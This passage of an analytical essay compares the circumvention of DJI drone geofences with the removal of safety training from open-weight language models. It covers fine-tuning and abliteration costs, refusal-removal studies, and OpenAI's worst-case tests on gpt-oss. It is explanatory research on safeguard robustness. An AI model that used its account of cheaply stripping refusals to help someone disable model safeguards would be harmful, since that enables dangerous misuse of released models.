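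Each DJI update gave the group something new to adapt to, so the group fell into its own cycle of updates, much like a software company maintaining a product. A war gave people a strong reason to keep going, even if DJI hoped the work would wear them out.

The group distributed its "1001" firmware only through service centres, where staff installed it on drones from special laptops, called terminals, that the group supplied. The terminals appear to have received new versions from the group's servers. Shakirov thinks the group restricted distribution to keep the firmware away from civilians and the Ukrainian army, although there were occasional reports that a version had leaked.

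The people who had removed DJI's restrictions then imposed their own by limiting who could have the firmware. They kept the file on machines they controlled, so owners had to get it from them. They must have understood the weakness of DJI's position, because they did not rely on a check inside the drone to decide who could have the file.

#### How many drones?

In August 2024 the group claimed to have altered more than 90,000 drones in about a year and to have more than 400 installation points, most of them in or near the combat zone. Its claimed total was 100,000 drones on 16 August, 200,000 on 2 March 2025, and 250,000 at the end of May.

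DroneXL reported that Samuel Bendett, an expert on the Russian military, doubted the first of these figures, and there is no way to verify it independently. The group had reason to exaggerate because it was promoting its own work and the war effort.

Shakirov still thinks the figures are plausible, and his arithmetic is fairly persuasive. The total rose from 100,000 to 200,000 between mid-August and early March, or roughly 500 drones a day. Across 400 centres, that is one or two drones per centre per day, which a single technician could manage. The later figures imply about 560 a day.

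This only shows that the network could have done the work. It doesn't show whether all the centres were active, whether the army could obtain that many suitable DJI drones, or how the group was counting. If the group counted a drone again when it came back for a newer version, the total would be too high. Many of the altered drones would also have been shot down or lost by the time the group announced its figures, so 250,000 is not an estimate of how many were flying.

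Even a tenth of the claimed number would be 25,000 drones, far more than in any other case described here. That would be enough to show that an organised group with skilled programmers and a reason to remove DJI's onboard limits can do so.

#### The attack on the servers

In July 2025 attackers broke into the group's servers, put a false message on the terminals' screens and then shut the servers down. The group told its service centres, which by then numbered in the hundreds, to disconnect their terminals until further notice.

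The attack raised fears that the attackers had tampered with the firmware itself, which could have given them hidden access to thousands of Russian drones. The group initially called this extremely unlikely, and later said it had checked the firmware that centres had installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. This is the group's own account, and it had good reason to want soldiers to keep trusting its product.

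Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote about the attack, but he thought Ukrainian military intelligence was a reasonable guess. The agency and a Ukrainian volunteer group had taken credit for a February 2024 attack on another Russian project that made custom firmware for drone controllers and monitors.

Shakirov estimated that each day the terminals were off could have meant 500 to 560 fewer altered drones, though the army had other ways of modifying DJI drones. The attack did not affect drones that already had "1001". The group's central servers let it control who received the firmware and also gave its enemies a single place to attack. Publishing the file would have avoided this weakness, but the group would have lost control over who used it.

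### Resale in China

Criminal cases in China give a better view of the ordinary trade, because the police seize records and count sales. The numbers are far smaller than the Russian ones and cover only sellers who got caught, so they are a poor guide to the size of the market. But the cases do show how the work is divided.

毛 (2025) reported that Shanghai police arrested a man named Xue in September 2025. His online drone repair business had made little money, so he began using illegal software from abroad to remove height limits and no-fly zones. Customers needed no skill, because Xue connected to their computers and removed the limits remotely. He had altered 27 drones and made more than 20,000 yuan (nearly $3,000).

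He charged about 500 yuan for an older drone and up to 1,500 yuan for a newer one. Newer models may have taken more work, which would mean DJI's improvements were making a difference, or their owners may simply have been willing to pay more.

In June 2026 the Shanghai police announced three more cases. According to the Beijing News report *无人机闯入浦东机场管制空域，“黑飞”背后衍生黑灰产业链* (俞, 2026), one suspect, Li, wrote his own programs for DJI drones and sold them through an online shop in Guangzhou. He earned over 50,000 yuan from more than 400 sales, or roughly 125 yuan a sale, and helped buyers install the programs one at a time. Another suspect, Liu, ran an aerial filming company. He bought software from foreign websites and used it on more than 40 drones belonging to his company, his friends and his clients, hoping to attract more filming work.

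The third man, Qian, seems to have been a customer with no part in the technical work. Police suspect that he bought an altered drone online and flew it into the controlled airspace around Shanghai's Pudong airport several times between September 2024 and July 2025, endangering aircraft using the runways.

Li's case shows most directly how a workaround can be reused, since one programmer was behind more than 400 sales. Liu's case is perhaps more typical of how workarounds spread. He depended on somebody else's software, but having it was enough to make him the local supplier for everyone he knew.

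Some sellers offered drones with the limits already removed. In 新华网's *网警侦破非法破解无人机案件，依法严惩“黑飞”幕后推手* (2026), China's Ministry of Public Security described a man named Hu who altered drones in Shenzhen and sold them online at a markup, making more than 20,000 yuan. In June 2026, a court sentenced him to eight months in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan for illegally controlling a computer information system.

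By November 2026, people could enter this trade without any technical ability. IT之家's *网络下载“破解禁飞”外挂后转手售卖牟利，上海警方抓获嫌疑人* (2026) describes a man named Wang, whom the police had fined a year earlier for flying in controlled airspace. In early October he downloaded software that removed no-fly restrictions and started reselling it on social media with a tutorial and remote help. The police placed him in administrative detention.

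### The altered app of October 2026

In October 2026 an altered version of DJI Fly was circulating in China. The original report, by the newspaper Haixia Dushi Bao, appears on 网易 as *盗版大疆APP宣称可关闭GPS、解除120米限高* (2026) ("Pirated DJI app claims to turn off GPS and remove 120-metre height limit"). The developer, who runs accounts on social media outside China, built the app from an older version of DJI's own. It was not in official app stores, but resellers on Chinese second-hand and social media platforms were asking 3 to 10 yuan for it (at most about $1.50), and it was also available free.

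The sellers claimed the app removed no-fly warnings, turned off the Remote ID broadcast, and raised the height limit in some areas from 120 metres to 500. They said it worked with several controllers that DJI was still selling.

A reporter tested the altered app in a no-fly zone in Fuzhou. An unmodified drone would not take off there, but with the altered app it did, and the controls and camera worked normally. This is good evidence that the app could bypass the take-off block, at least for that drone in that place. The report describes no similar test of the height or Remote ID claims, which are based only on what the sellers said.

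The prices reported since 2017 have come down a long way:

| Date | What the buyer got | Reported price | Approximate price in dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Software or hardware from a Russian company | $350 | $350 | Reagan |
| September 2025 | Remote removal by a seller | 500 to 1,500 yuan | $70 to $210 | 毛 |
| March 2026 | A program, with help installing it | 125 yuan on average | $18 | 俞 |
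| October 2026 | An altered app | Free, or 3 to 10 yuan | Up to $1.50 | 网易 |

The table isn't a clean measure of how the strength of DJI's limits changed, because it lists different products for different drones, sold in different countries. Prices also fell partly because the labour disappeared. Xue's customers were paying for his time, whereas someone who buys the app for 3 yuan is paying a reseller for a free file. Still, an impatient owner who would never have spent $350 might well spend 3 yuan.

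DJI urged people not to download control software it had not verified. It warned that such tools bypass airspace supervision and can lead to crashes and collisions, and that users may be breaking drone regulations and would face the legal consequences. In 2020, the company had said it would disable altered apps whose users refused the official version. In its reported response to this app, it did not announce a new update or a plan to shut the app down.

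## Why did DJI replace no-fly zones with warnings, and what happened afterwards?

DJI lifted its no-fly zone blocks in the United States on 13 January 2025, after doing the same in several European countries. By the time the altered app was circulating in China, American owners no longer needed such an app to enter those zones.

DJI began replacing no-fly zones with warnings in January 2024, in the United Kingdom and a few EU members, including Belgium, Germany and France. DJI says it started with European countries whose official drone maps already met the technical standards. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June 2024. The remaining EU countries were due to get the change in January 2025, the same month as the United States.

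The American update covered most of DJI's consumer and business drones and was delivered through its flight apps, DJI Fly and DJI Pilot. It replaced DJI's own map with FAA data and turned Restricted Zones into Enhanced Warning Zones. Pilots who once had to apply to DJI's staff could now dismiss a warning and take off, although they still legally needed the FAA's permission.

DJI objected to claims that it had scrapped its GEO system, and the map and alerts did remain. But GEO no longer stopped anyone from flying in the places where its restrictions had been strictest.

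The change also took effect only if the owner connected the app to the internet and clicked "Update" on a pop-up message. Drones that were never updated presumably still could not fly in the old zones.

### DJI's reasons

DJI's main argument was that regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight. The FAA told Popular Science that it does not require drone makers to install geofencing (*New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*). Several years earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Gatwick-Style Drone Chaos Could Happen Here, Absent FAA Clarity* had reported that federal rules put the duty on users, whether or not their drones had a geofence.

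All this was also true when DJI was adding no-fly zones, so it doesn't explain why the company changed its mind. In an interview summarised by TechSpot, Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said geofencing had filled a gap in regulation when consumer drones were new. He said regulators had since chosen other tools, such as pilot training, airspace approvals and Remote ID. DJI added that regulators had not made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade.

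That is a fair account of what regulators did, but deciding who is responsible for a flight doesn't settle whether a block prevents accidents. Automatic emergency braking prevents some crashes even though drivers are responsible for braking.

DJI's other two reasons were more practical. Its manual reviews caused delays, which it said were worst for public safety agencies, and its airport map differed from the FAA's, which confused pilots about where they could fly. DJI had based its bow-tie zones on Annex 14, an international standard for the airspace around runways.

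Both complaints were reasonable, but DJI could have addressed them while keeping some blocks. It could have shown the FAA's map everywhere and still blocked take-off beside runways. It could also have asked the FAA to issue an unlock code with each approval, as Robbins and Wallace had suggested in 2019. Issuing codes would have required the agency's cooperation, and perhaps a separate arrangement in every country, so DJI may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

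Staff had to read every unlock application, so DJI may also have ended the zones partly to save money. The Verge's *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, a summary of an interview with Welsh and a colleague, notes that the change stood to reduce DJI's staffing costs.

DJI also said the European changes had produced "no evidence of increased risk". It cited no study, so the statement could mean that risk stayed the same or that nobody had measured it.

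### Was the system always educational?

DJI's claim that GEO had always been educational is harder to accept, because the company described its early no-fly zones quite differently.

In January 2015, an off-duty government employee who had been drinking crashed a DJI Phantom on the White House grounds. Within days, DJI released a firmware update that disabled flights over Washington, part of a larger expansion of its airport zones. According to The Robot Report, a company spokesman said the restrictions would apply in every flight mode as long as the drone had a satellite signal. The restrictions were therefore meant to prevent flights, rather than just teach pilots where not to fly.

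DJI's announcement of GEO that November was more mixed, promising pilots "up-to-date guidance" but also introducing a default block on flights in sensitive places (DJI, 2015). A 2016 report on the app's launch, Digital Imaging Reporter's *DJI GO App Now with GEO Geofencing*, described safe flight as ultimately the pilot's responsibility and geofencing as a way to make compliance easier.

DJI's claim has some support. The company had long treated pilots as responsible, and over most of the area GEO covered, the system only warned them. A pilot whose drone would not start also learned something about the airspace. But in Restricted Zones, the drone enforced the boundary whether or not the pilot learned anything, and DJI had spent years trying to stop pilots from bypassing it.

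TechSpot reports that Welsh also argued that geofencing had never been foolproof. This argument is much easier to defend, since it doesn't require DJI to pretend that the blocks were something else, and the Russian and Chinese modifications support it.

### Schulman's objections

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, promoted GEO when the company added it to its app in 2016. When DJI announced the American change, he wrote on X that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him calling the change a remarkable shift that could have an enormous impact, especially among pilots who know less about airspace restrictions.

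In a post quoted by C-UAS Hub, he also pointed out that almost exactly ten years after the White House crash, DJI was replacing the feature that would automatically impede such a flight with "warnings that the user can choose to ignore".

Schulman was defending a system he had helped promote to the public, though he also had inside knowledge of it. His posts did not set out the evidence he had in mind. The Embry-Riddle counts from 2018 support his view, though they could not show how many flights the blocks had prevented.

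A former member of a counter-drone team described in Commercial UAV News how, while guarding restricted airspace, the team had dozens of times detected a DJI drone or its controller switching off and on again. The pilot was evidently trying to work out why the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot and explain the rules before the drone took off.

This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't include a count of how often the police arrived in time. It still provides some evidence about prevented flights, which are missing from the Embry-Riddle data. These pilots were in the restricted area and trying to take off, so the block hindered at least some people who would otherwise have flown there.

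The same writer insisted that the zones had never really prevented flights in restricted airspace, since a pilot could get an unlock code or use a hack. This is compatible with the writer's earlier statement if the two apply to different owners. A pilot who keeps restarting a drone in confusion doesn't have a hack and probably doesn't know that one exists.

DJI responded to safety concerns by saying that Remote ID now makes it easier to identify pilots who break the rules. Engadget points out that owners can turn Remote ID off on drones weighing less than 250 grams, which previously had the same geofencing as heavier ones.

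### Did politics play a part?

When DJI made the change, it faced a US ban on new sales unless a federal agency found by December 2025 that the company posed no national security risk, according to DroneXL (2025). Import restrictions had reportedly already kept one of its newest drones, the Air 3S, off the American market. Heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* raised the possibility that DJI no longer wanted to help secure American airspace.

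DJI rejected this, saying that politics did not drive its safety decisions and that it had planned the American update months earlier but delayed it to make sure it worked. IDGA's *DJI Removes Key Flight Restriction Solution in US* reports that DJI also denied reacting to possible tariffs from the incoming Trump administration.

The European dates support DJI's account. It had started lifting the blocks in Britain, France and Germany a year earlier, so the policy can't have begun as a response to the events of January 2025. Politics could still have affected when DJI made the change in America, but retaliation would have been a poor strategy, because DJI was trying to persuade American officials that it was safe to deal with, and it removed a safety feature four days after one of its drones hit a firefighting plane near Los Angeles.

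It seems more likely that DJI wanted to save money and end a steady stream of customer complaints. Both motives are also consistent with the reasons it gave in public.

### Drone sightings near airports

If the blocks had been stopping many flights, more drones should have appeared near airports after January 2025. The longest-running public record is the FAA's list of reported sightings. The reports come from pilots, members of the public and police, according to the FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports*.

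The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event* (2025) gives the counts for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, and Scientific American gives an approximate count for summer 2024. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives the counts for the five quarters from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The annual totals come from ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026).

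| Period | 2024 (blocks) | 2025 (warnings from 13 January) | 2026 (warnings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 327 | 411 | 320 |
| April to June | Under 950, combined with October to December | 617 | 601 |
| July to September | More than 400 | 532 | – |
| October to December | Combined with April to June | 304 | – |
| Total | 1,674 | 1,859 | 919 in the first half |

The combined figure for 2024 is the annual total minus the other two quarters. The quarterly counts for 2025 add up to 1,864, five more than the total, perhaps because the FAA corrected some entries. In mid-November 2026, *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?* (Khan, 2026) still used the spring count as the latest.

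Drone sightings rose after DJI removed the blocks, but the increase did not last. Sightings in the first quarter of 2025 were about 26% higher than a year earlier, and the total for the year rose by 11%. In the first quarter of 2026, sightings were 22% lower than a year earlier and slightly lower than in the same quarter of 2024, when the blocks were still in force. Sightings in spring 2026 were also a little lower than in spring 2025.

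Drone sightings were falling in 2026 when each quarter is compared with the same quarter a year earlier, which avoids seasonal effects. Khan treats the rise from 320 sightings in the first quarter of 2026 to 601 in the second as a sign of a national security crisis, but most of that rise is probably due to the weather. Sightings also rose by half between the same two quarters of 2025, and Magill notes that reports tend to increase in the warmer months.

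A longer comparison doesn't show an obvious effect either. The FAA recorded 382 drone sightings in the last quarter of 2019, when DJI's blocks were in place, and 304 in the last quarter of 2025, after DJI had removed them.

This record shows no sign of a large, lasting increase in reported sightings, which is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But reported sightings are a poor measure of what the blocks did, so the record isn't good evidence that the blocks were useless.

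### What a sighting measures

Many of the reports may not involve drones. In June 2026 an airline crew reported a possible drone while approaching Newark, but the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorised drone near the airport. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet while approaching JFK, and an inspection found no damage to the aircraft. ABC7 New York mentions a drone reported near Newark at 16,000 feet, which is implausibly high for an ordinary camera drone.

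Public attention can also change the number of reports without any change in the number of flights. In late 2024, people in New Jersey and neighbouring states began reporting mysterious drones, and federal agencies received more than 5,000 reports within weeks. The agencies concluded that some of the sightings were lawful drones and others were planes, helicopters or stars, according to OPB's *Federal regulators prohibit drone flights in dozens of locations across New Jersey* (2024). This was just before DJI made its change, so some of the rise in early 2025 may have come from people who were still watching for drones.

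Most drone flights never lead to a report. Near Daytona Beach, ASSURE detected 335 drone flights between February and August 2024. The FAA lists only five drone sightings there for the first nine months of that year, and 21 for the decade from late 2014. ASSURE also found that where drones flew most often did not reliably predict where people reported seeing them.

Even if a sighting in the FAA's list really was a drone, it may have been far from any area DJI used to block. The strictest zones were narrow rectangles around the runways, while "near an airport" can mean several miles away. The reports include the location, the aircraft's height and whether the aircraft had to take evasive action, but a pilot who glimpses a drone for a second usually can't tell who made it, let alone which version of DJI's map it was using.

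Drone collisions are firmer evidence because they tend to leave physical damage. The FAA counts at least 17 confirmed or probable collisions with planes, helicopters and hot air balloons between 2017 and April 2026. That is fewer than two a year, far too few to detect the effect of one company's update.

### Drones over wildfires

The US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, according to its own account, *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026). The agency's national total for seven earlier years combined was 125.

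But 184 of the 218 came from just two fires, Eaton and Palisades, which threatened Los Angeles in January 2025. The Palisades Fire began six days before DJI's American update, so some of those flights probably happened while the blocks were still in force. Both fires were also beside a very large city, where many people own drones and had reason to check on the fires.

The authorities were also looking for drones much harder than usual. After the collision with the firefighting plane on 9 January, the FBI and local agencies formed a task force with equipment that could detect a drone as soon as its owner switched it on. In one day they made 49 detections and intercepts. Most of those drones might have gone unrecorded at an earlier fire, where only busy pilots could have spotted them.

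Without the two Los Angeles fires, the count for 2025 is 34. That is still nearly twice the earlier average of about 18 a year, though a difference of 16 could easily come from where that year's fires burned.

The 2026 figures are more worrying. The National Interagency Fire Center had counted 19 incursions by 20 July, according to a graphic published by Utah Public Radio (2026). By late August the Forest Service had reported 67, according to DroneXL (2026), already about double the 2025 figure outside Los Angeles. The sheriff of Spokane County, Washington, reported 26 in one day, four of them in the path of working aircraft. If the national figure includes that day, Spokane County accounts for more than a third of it.

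These totals also depend on which agency is counting. The Interior Department (2026) recorded 53 incursions in 2025, while the Forest Service recorded 218. The Interior Department said that 44 of its 53 had interfered with or threatened firefighting flights.

The idea that removing the blocks led to more incursions therefore fits the wildfire record somewhat better than the airport record. The wildfire record is still weak evidence, because the old system may often have failed to block flights near fires when its maps were out of date.

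### What ASSURE found and predicted

ASSURE's A50 study has better data than the sighting lists because it used receivers instead of eyewitnesses. It recorded 5,171 drone flights at sites in Indiana and Florida between November 2023 and November 2024. But it ended about two months before DJI's change in the United States, so it can't show what happened afterwards.

The data show that the blocks had not kept drones away from every sensitive place. Flights clustered closer to airports than most of the areas covered by the FAA's automated approvals. The researchers could not tell whether the pilots had another kind of permission. In Terre Haute, Indiana, they found one suspicious flight that started at a fast-food restaurant, crossed a federal prison and continued over the county jail.

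The researchers wrote in their report that the effect of DJI's update was unknown, but predicted that it would probably increase incursions around airports, heliports, prisons and temporarily closed airspace, mainly because there are so many DJI drones. According to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, ASSURE research found that DJI made more than 96% of the drones it detected. When that many drones lose a safeguard, even a slight change in pilots' behaviour could cause many more incursions.

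That prediction is sensible, but A50 can't test it because it has no data from after the change. A follow-on project, A83, is meant to extend the traffic analysis.

### Why the totals cannot settle it

Even if the next set of figures showed a clear increase, it wouldn't be clear that DJI had caused it, because the number of drones has been growing too. The GAO (2024), the US Congress's audit office, said that the country would soon have nearly 3 million. If the number in use grew by 11% in a year and owners behaved as before, sightings would also rise by about 11%, as they did in 2025.

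Drone detection has also improved, in at least one place in the same month as DJI's update. In January 2025 the sheriff's office in Suffolk County, New York, stepped up its monitoring around Gabreski Airport with equipment that could locate both a drone and its operator. It found operators including property photographers and hobbyists, according to incident reports obtained by the Long Island newspaper Newsday. The office had previously relied on eyewitnesses, and a second Newsday report says deputies often found low flights that were not interfering with air traffic. Anyone who compared the airport's records for 2024 and 2025 would see more drones and might blame DJI for an increase that better detection could explain.

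A before-and-after comparison could also understate the update's effect. Drones that never installed the update would have kept their blocks, so the 2025 figures mix drones with and without them. If only half the owners had accepted the update by the summer, the comparison would show roughly half of its full effect. DJI has not said how many accepted it.

### A comparison that could

A better test would count detected flights inside the old no-fly zones before and after the change, using the same receivers in the same places during the same months of the year. It would use DJI's old map for both periods, and would also count flights in the surrounding area where DJI had only ever given warnings.

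Flights around the old no-fly zones give an estimate of how many there would have been inside if the blocks had stayed, because better weather, more drones or more public interest should affect both areas in much the same way. Suppose the receivers logged 4 flights inside the zones and 200 around them in one spring with the blocks, then 30 inside and 260 around them in a later spring without the blocks. Flights in the surrounding area grew by 30%, and the same growth would have taken the inside count from 4 to about 5. The other 25 flights would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of removing the blocks.

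Small numbers would be less of a problem than they might seem. In Tampa in 2018, none of the 258 detections were in a Restricted Zone. If each detection is treated as independent, that puts the true share below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. A later study that found 13 in 258, or 5%, would be hard to dismiss as chance. (The detections weren't really independent, because some pilots flew several times, so a careful study would count pilots as well as flights.)

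The comparison would also have to account for Remote ID, which was still spreading when DJI made its change. FAA figures quoted by ASSURE show that by April 2025 about half of commercially registered drones had it, and fewer than a third of recreational registrations did. If more drones broadcast a signal each year, receivers will detect more drones even if nobody flies more. Limiting the comparison to drone models that had Remote ID throughout would help. So would putting receivers at large hub airports, which the A50 team could not do because of access restrictions and legal approvals.

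Researchers should then match the flights to FAA approvals, because the raw count doesn't distinguish flights with permission from those without. If inspectors and fire crews with permission made all 25 extra flights in the example, DJI would have achieved what it said it wanted. Schulman would have the stronger case if none of those flights had permission.

Europe may offer an even better test, because DJI changed the rules there in stages. For most of 2024, German pilots could dismiss warnings in the kinds of places where pilots in some other EU countries were still blocked from flying. If incursions rose in Germany but not in those countries, a Europe-wide trend could not easily explain the difference. The comparison would also test DJI's statement that the European change had not increased risk.

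### When the maker withdraws the limit

DJI removed its own limits through a free official update, so its customers didn't need to bypass them. The update reached far more kinds of drone than any single hack.

DJI could also loosen the limit more easily than it had tightened it. When DJI added the Washington no-fly zone in 2015, owners could decline the update and miss only later features, as Fortune (2015) reported. The people with the most reason to decline were those who wanted to fly there. In 2025 the same people had good reason to install the update, which removed the blocks. Most owners who ignored the pop-up and kept their blocks probably had no plans to fly near a runway, though some careless pilots among them may have kept a useful safeguard by accident.

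No law prevented DJI from removing the blocks, which it had installed voluntarily. They took up staff time and drew complaints from customers, while much of the benefit went to airline passengers and firefighting crews who had not bought its drones. The former counter-drone worker called the original zones a good business decision, since drones that cause trouble are bad for sales. A company can reconsider such a decision when its costs or its market change.

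Airports and prisons that had come to rely on the zones had no say in DJI's decision to remove them. A geofence that no owner could break would not have been enough to protect these sites, because the same update would have removed it. DJI could restore the blocks with another update, but owners who preferred the warnings could refuse to install it.

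## Why can whoever holds a model's weights remove its safety training?

An open-weight model's refusals come from the same weights as its useful answers, and a little more training can change the refusals. Nobody has to find and disable a separate check, as they would with DJI's geofence.

### What safety training changes

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text, including websites, books and computer code. It repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely next time. To predict the text of chemistry papers well, a model has to learn a lot of chemistry. Some of that knowledge is dangerous in the wrong hands, but doctors and safety inspectors need much of it too.

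After pretraining, the model is good at continuing text but isn't yet a reliable assistant. Given a question, it might answer, or it might list more questions. The maker trains it further, on far less text, to respond helpfully. Safety training is part of this stage. The maker gives the model refusals to imitate, or rewards it for refusing, until a refusal becomes the most likely response to a harmful request.

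Safety training makes a model less likely to answer dangerous questions, but the knowledge needed to answer them remains in its weights. Suppose a model answers a dangerous chemistry question 95 times out of 100 before safety training and once in 100 afterwards. That drop does not require any loss of chemistry knowledge, so an owner can raise the rate again by training the model to comply, without teaching it any chemistry.

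*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews research that supports this explanation. One group found that a common training method left a model's ability to write toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models and found that refusal depended on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When they suppressed the pattern, the models largely stopped refusing. "Abliteration" means editing a model's weights to get this effect without further training. Later researchers disagree about whether a single pattern fully explains refusal, but that matters more to people designing defences than to an owner who only wants to remove the refusals.

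### What it costs to undo

A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token, with about two used to make the model's prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

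Suppose a maker pretrains a model on 15 trillion tokens and an owner later fine-tunes it on 10 million. These figures are illustrative and don't describe a particular model. The model is the same size both times, so the 6 and the number of parameters cancel out, leaving only the tokens:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,500,000

Pretraining takes 1.5 million times as much computation as the fine-tuning. If the pretraining cost $30 million, the fine-tuning would cost $20 at the same rate, or $100 if the owner went through the data five times.

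Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

The ratio leaves out things such as the time people spend preparing data and the attempts that fail. The largest open-weight models also need expensive machines just to run. But some methods need even less computation than the formula implies, because they adjust only a small part of the model or, like abliteration, avoid training altogether.

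An owner who downloads a model gets the results of the maker's expensive pretraining, so that expense doesn't make the refusals harder to remove. If the maker had pretrained the same model on twice as much text, its computing bill would have doubled, but the owner's bill for removing the refusals would still be $20.

### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* how little fine-tuning it takes to remove safety training. They tested a small open-weight Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

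| Model | Fine-tuned on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 | A common set of harmless instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The same harmless instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |

(GPT-3.5 Turbo has two starting figures because the researchers used different standing instructions in the two tests.)

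Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on just 10 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to teach their models to behave safely. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training made "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

The effects of harmless data are smaller but matter more for careless owners. A developer who fine-tunes a model to answer school homework questions has no reason to expect it to become more willing to help with fraud. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might partly forget its safety training as it learned something new, or that training it to be more helpful might conflict with training it to refuse. Refusals weakened unevenly, with malware and fraud among the areas most affected, so a developer who spot-checked a few other topics could easily miss the problem.

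Mixing refusals into the new training data helped but did not restore the original behaviour. When the rest of the data was harmless instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure fell from 31.8% to about 22%, still around four times its level before the new training.

### Have newer models become harder to alter?

Both of those models are now long out of date, and makers have had three years to respond.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals in more recent experiments. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two models complied with more harmful requests after training on ordinary material such as maths problems and computer code. But one was the same small Llama 2 model and the other was an early model from the French company Mistral, so this confirms the old result without showing that it holds for current models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that the effect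 is hard to prevent because a filter for harmful training data won't catch examples that contain nothing harmful.

In 2025 OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss, a model that had been through the company's latest safety training, to comply with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell close to 0%, while its scores on general tests held up. OpenAI needed only "mild" adjustments to its method to keep the model's abilities intact.

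Young tested whether safety training is harder to remove from newer models, using five pairs of older and newer open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Young applied the same removal methods to each model with the same nominal effort, then tested it on 972 harmful requests not used in the removal. After removal with the established methods, the difference in refusal rate between the newer and older model ranged from a drop of 1 percentage point to a rise of 37 points. With a newer method, it ranged from a drop of 26 points to a rise of 34.

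Some newer models kept many more of their refusals, but others were no harder to alter, or were easier. The clearest increase was in the OLMo pair, and several of the other differences could have come from chance variation between runs. Young also capped the effort spent on each model, so the experiment can't show what would happen if someone kept trying. An extra 37 points of refusal might deter an owner who gives up after one attempt.

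Some makers do little to stop people from removing safety training. In September 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the hosted Claude models, examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. After the researchers removed the safeguards, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in arguing for hosted models, but OpenAI's result for its own model was almost the same.

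### Removing refusals is different from adding ability

An owner who removes a model's refusals gets access to whatever the model could already do. If the model has little information about viruses, it will no longer refuse to give advice about them, but the advice will be bad.

In one study from Young's review, a model's rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose from 10% to 47% after researchers suppressed its refusals, but its score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, altered coding models agreed to plant vulnerabilities in software, and their success rate depended on the size of the model.

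Removing safeguards is more dangerous when the model is more capable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares the dangerous abilities displayed by Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after researchers removed their safeguards. The difference was greater in the larger models because the safeguards had been suppressing more ability. A maker that tests a model only with its safeguards in place will therefore underestimate the risk of releasing it, and the error will tend to grow as its models improve.

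Giving the model a new ability is a separate task from removing its safety training, and it takes suitable data, expertise and usually far more computation.

Makers can reduce a model's abilities as well as train it to refuse requests. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Stokel-Walker found someone on Hugging Face advertising an "unrestricted" version. If Moonshot did take out the ability, removing the refusals would not restore it. An owner might still be able to restore it with more training, depending on how well makers can protect the weights against tampering.

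### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger of the two models. The resulting paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers then trained the model as such an attacker might, using the company's most effective internal methods.

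They first removed the refusals. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another in hacking, using practice security puzzles. This attack cost much more than the ones that took a few dollars, because it was also meant to make the model more capable.

The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, so that they were comparing the models' capabilities rather than their tendency to refuse. They also compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, because releasing gpt-oss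 would add less risk if people could already download something just as capable.

#### Biology

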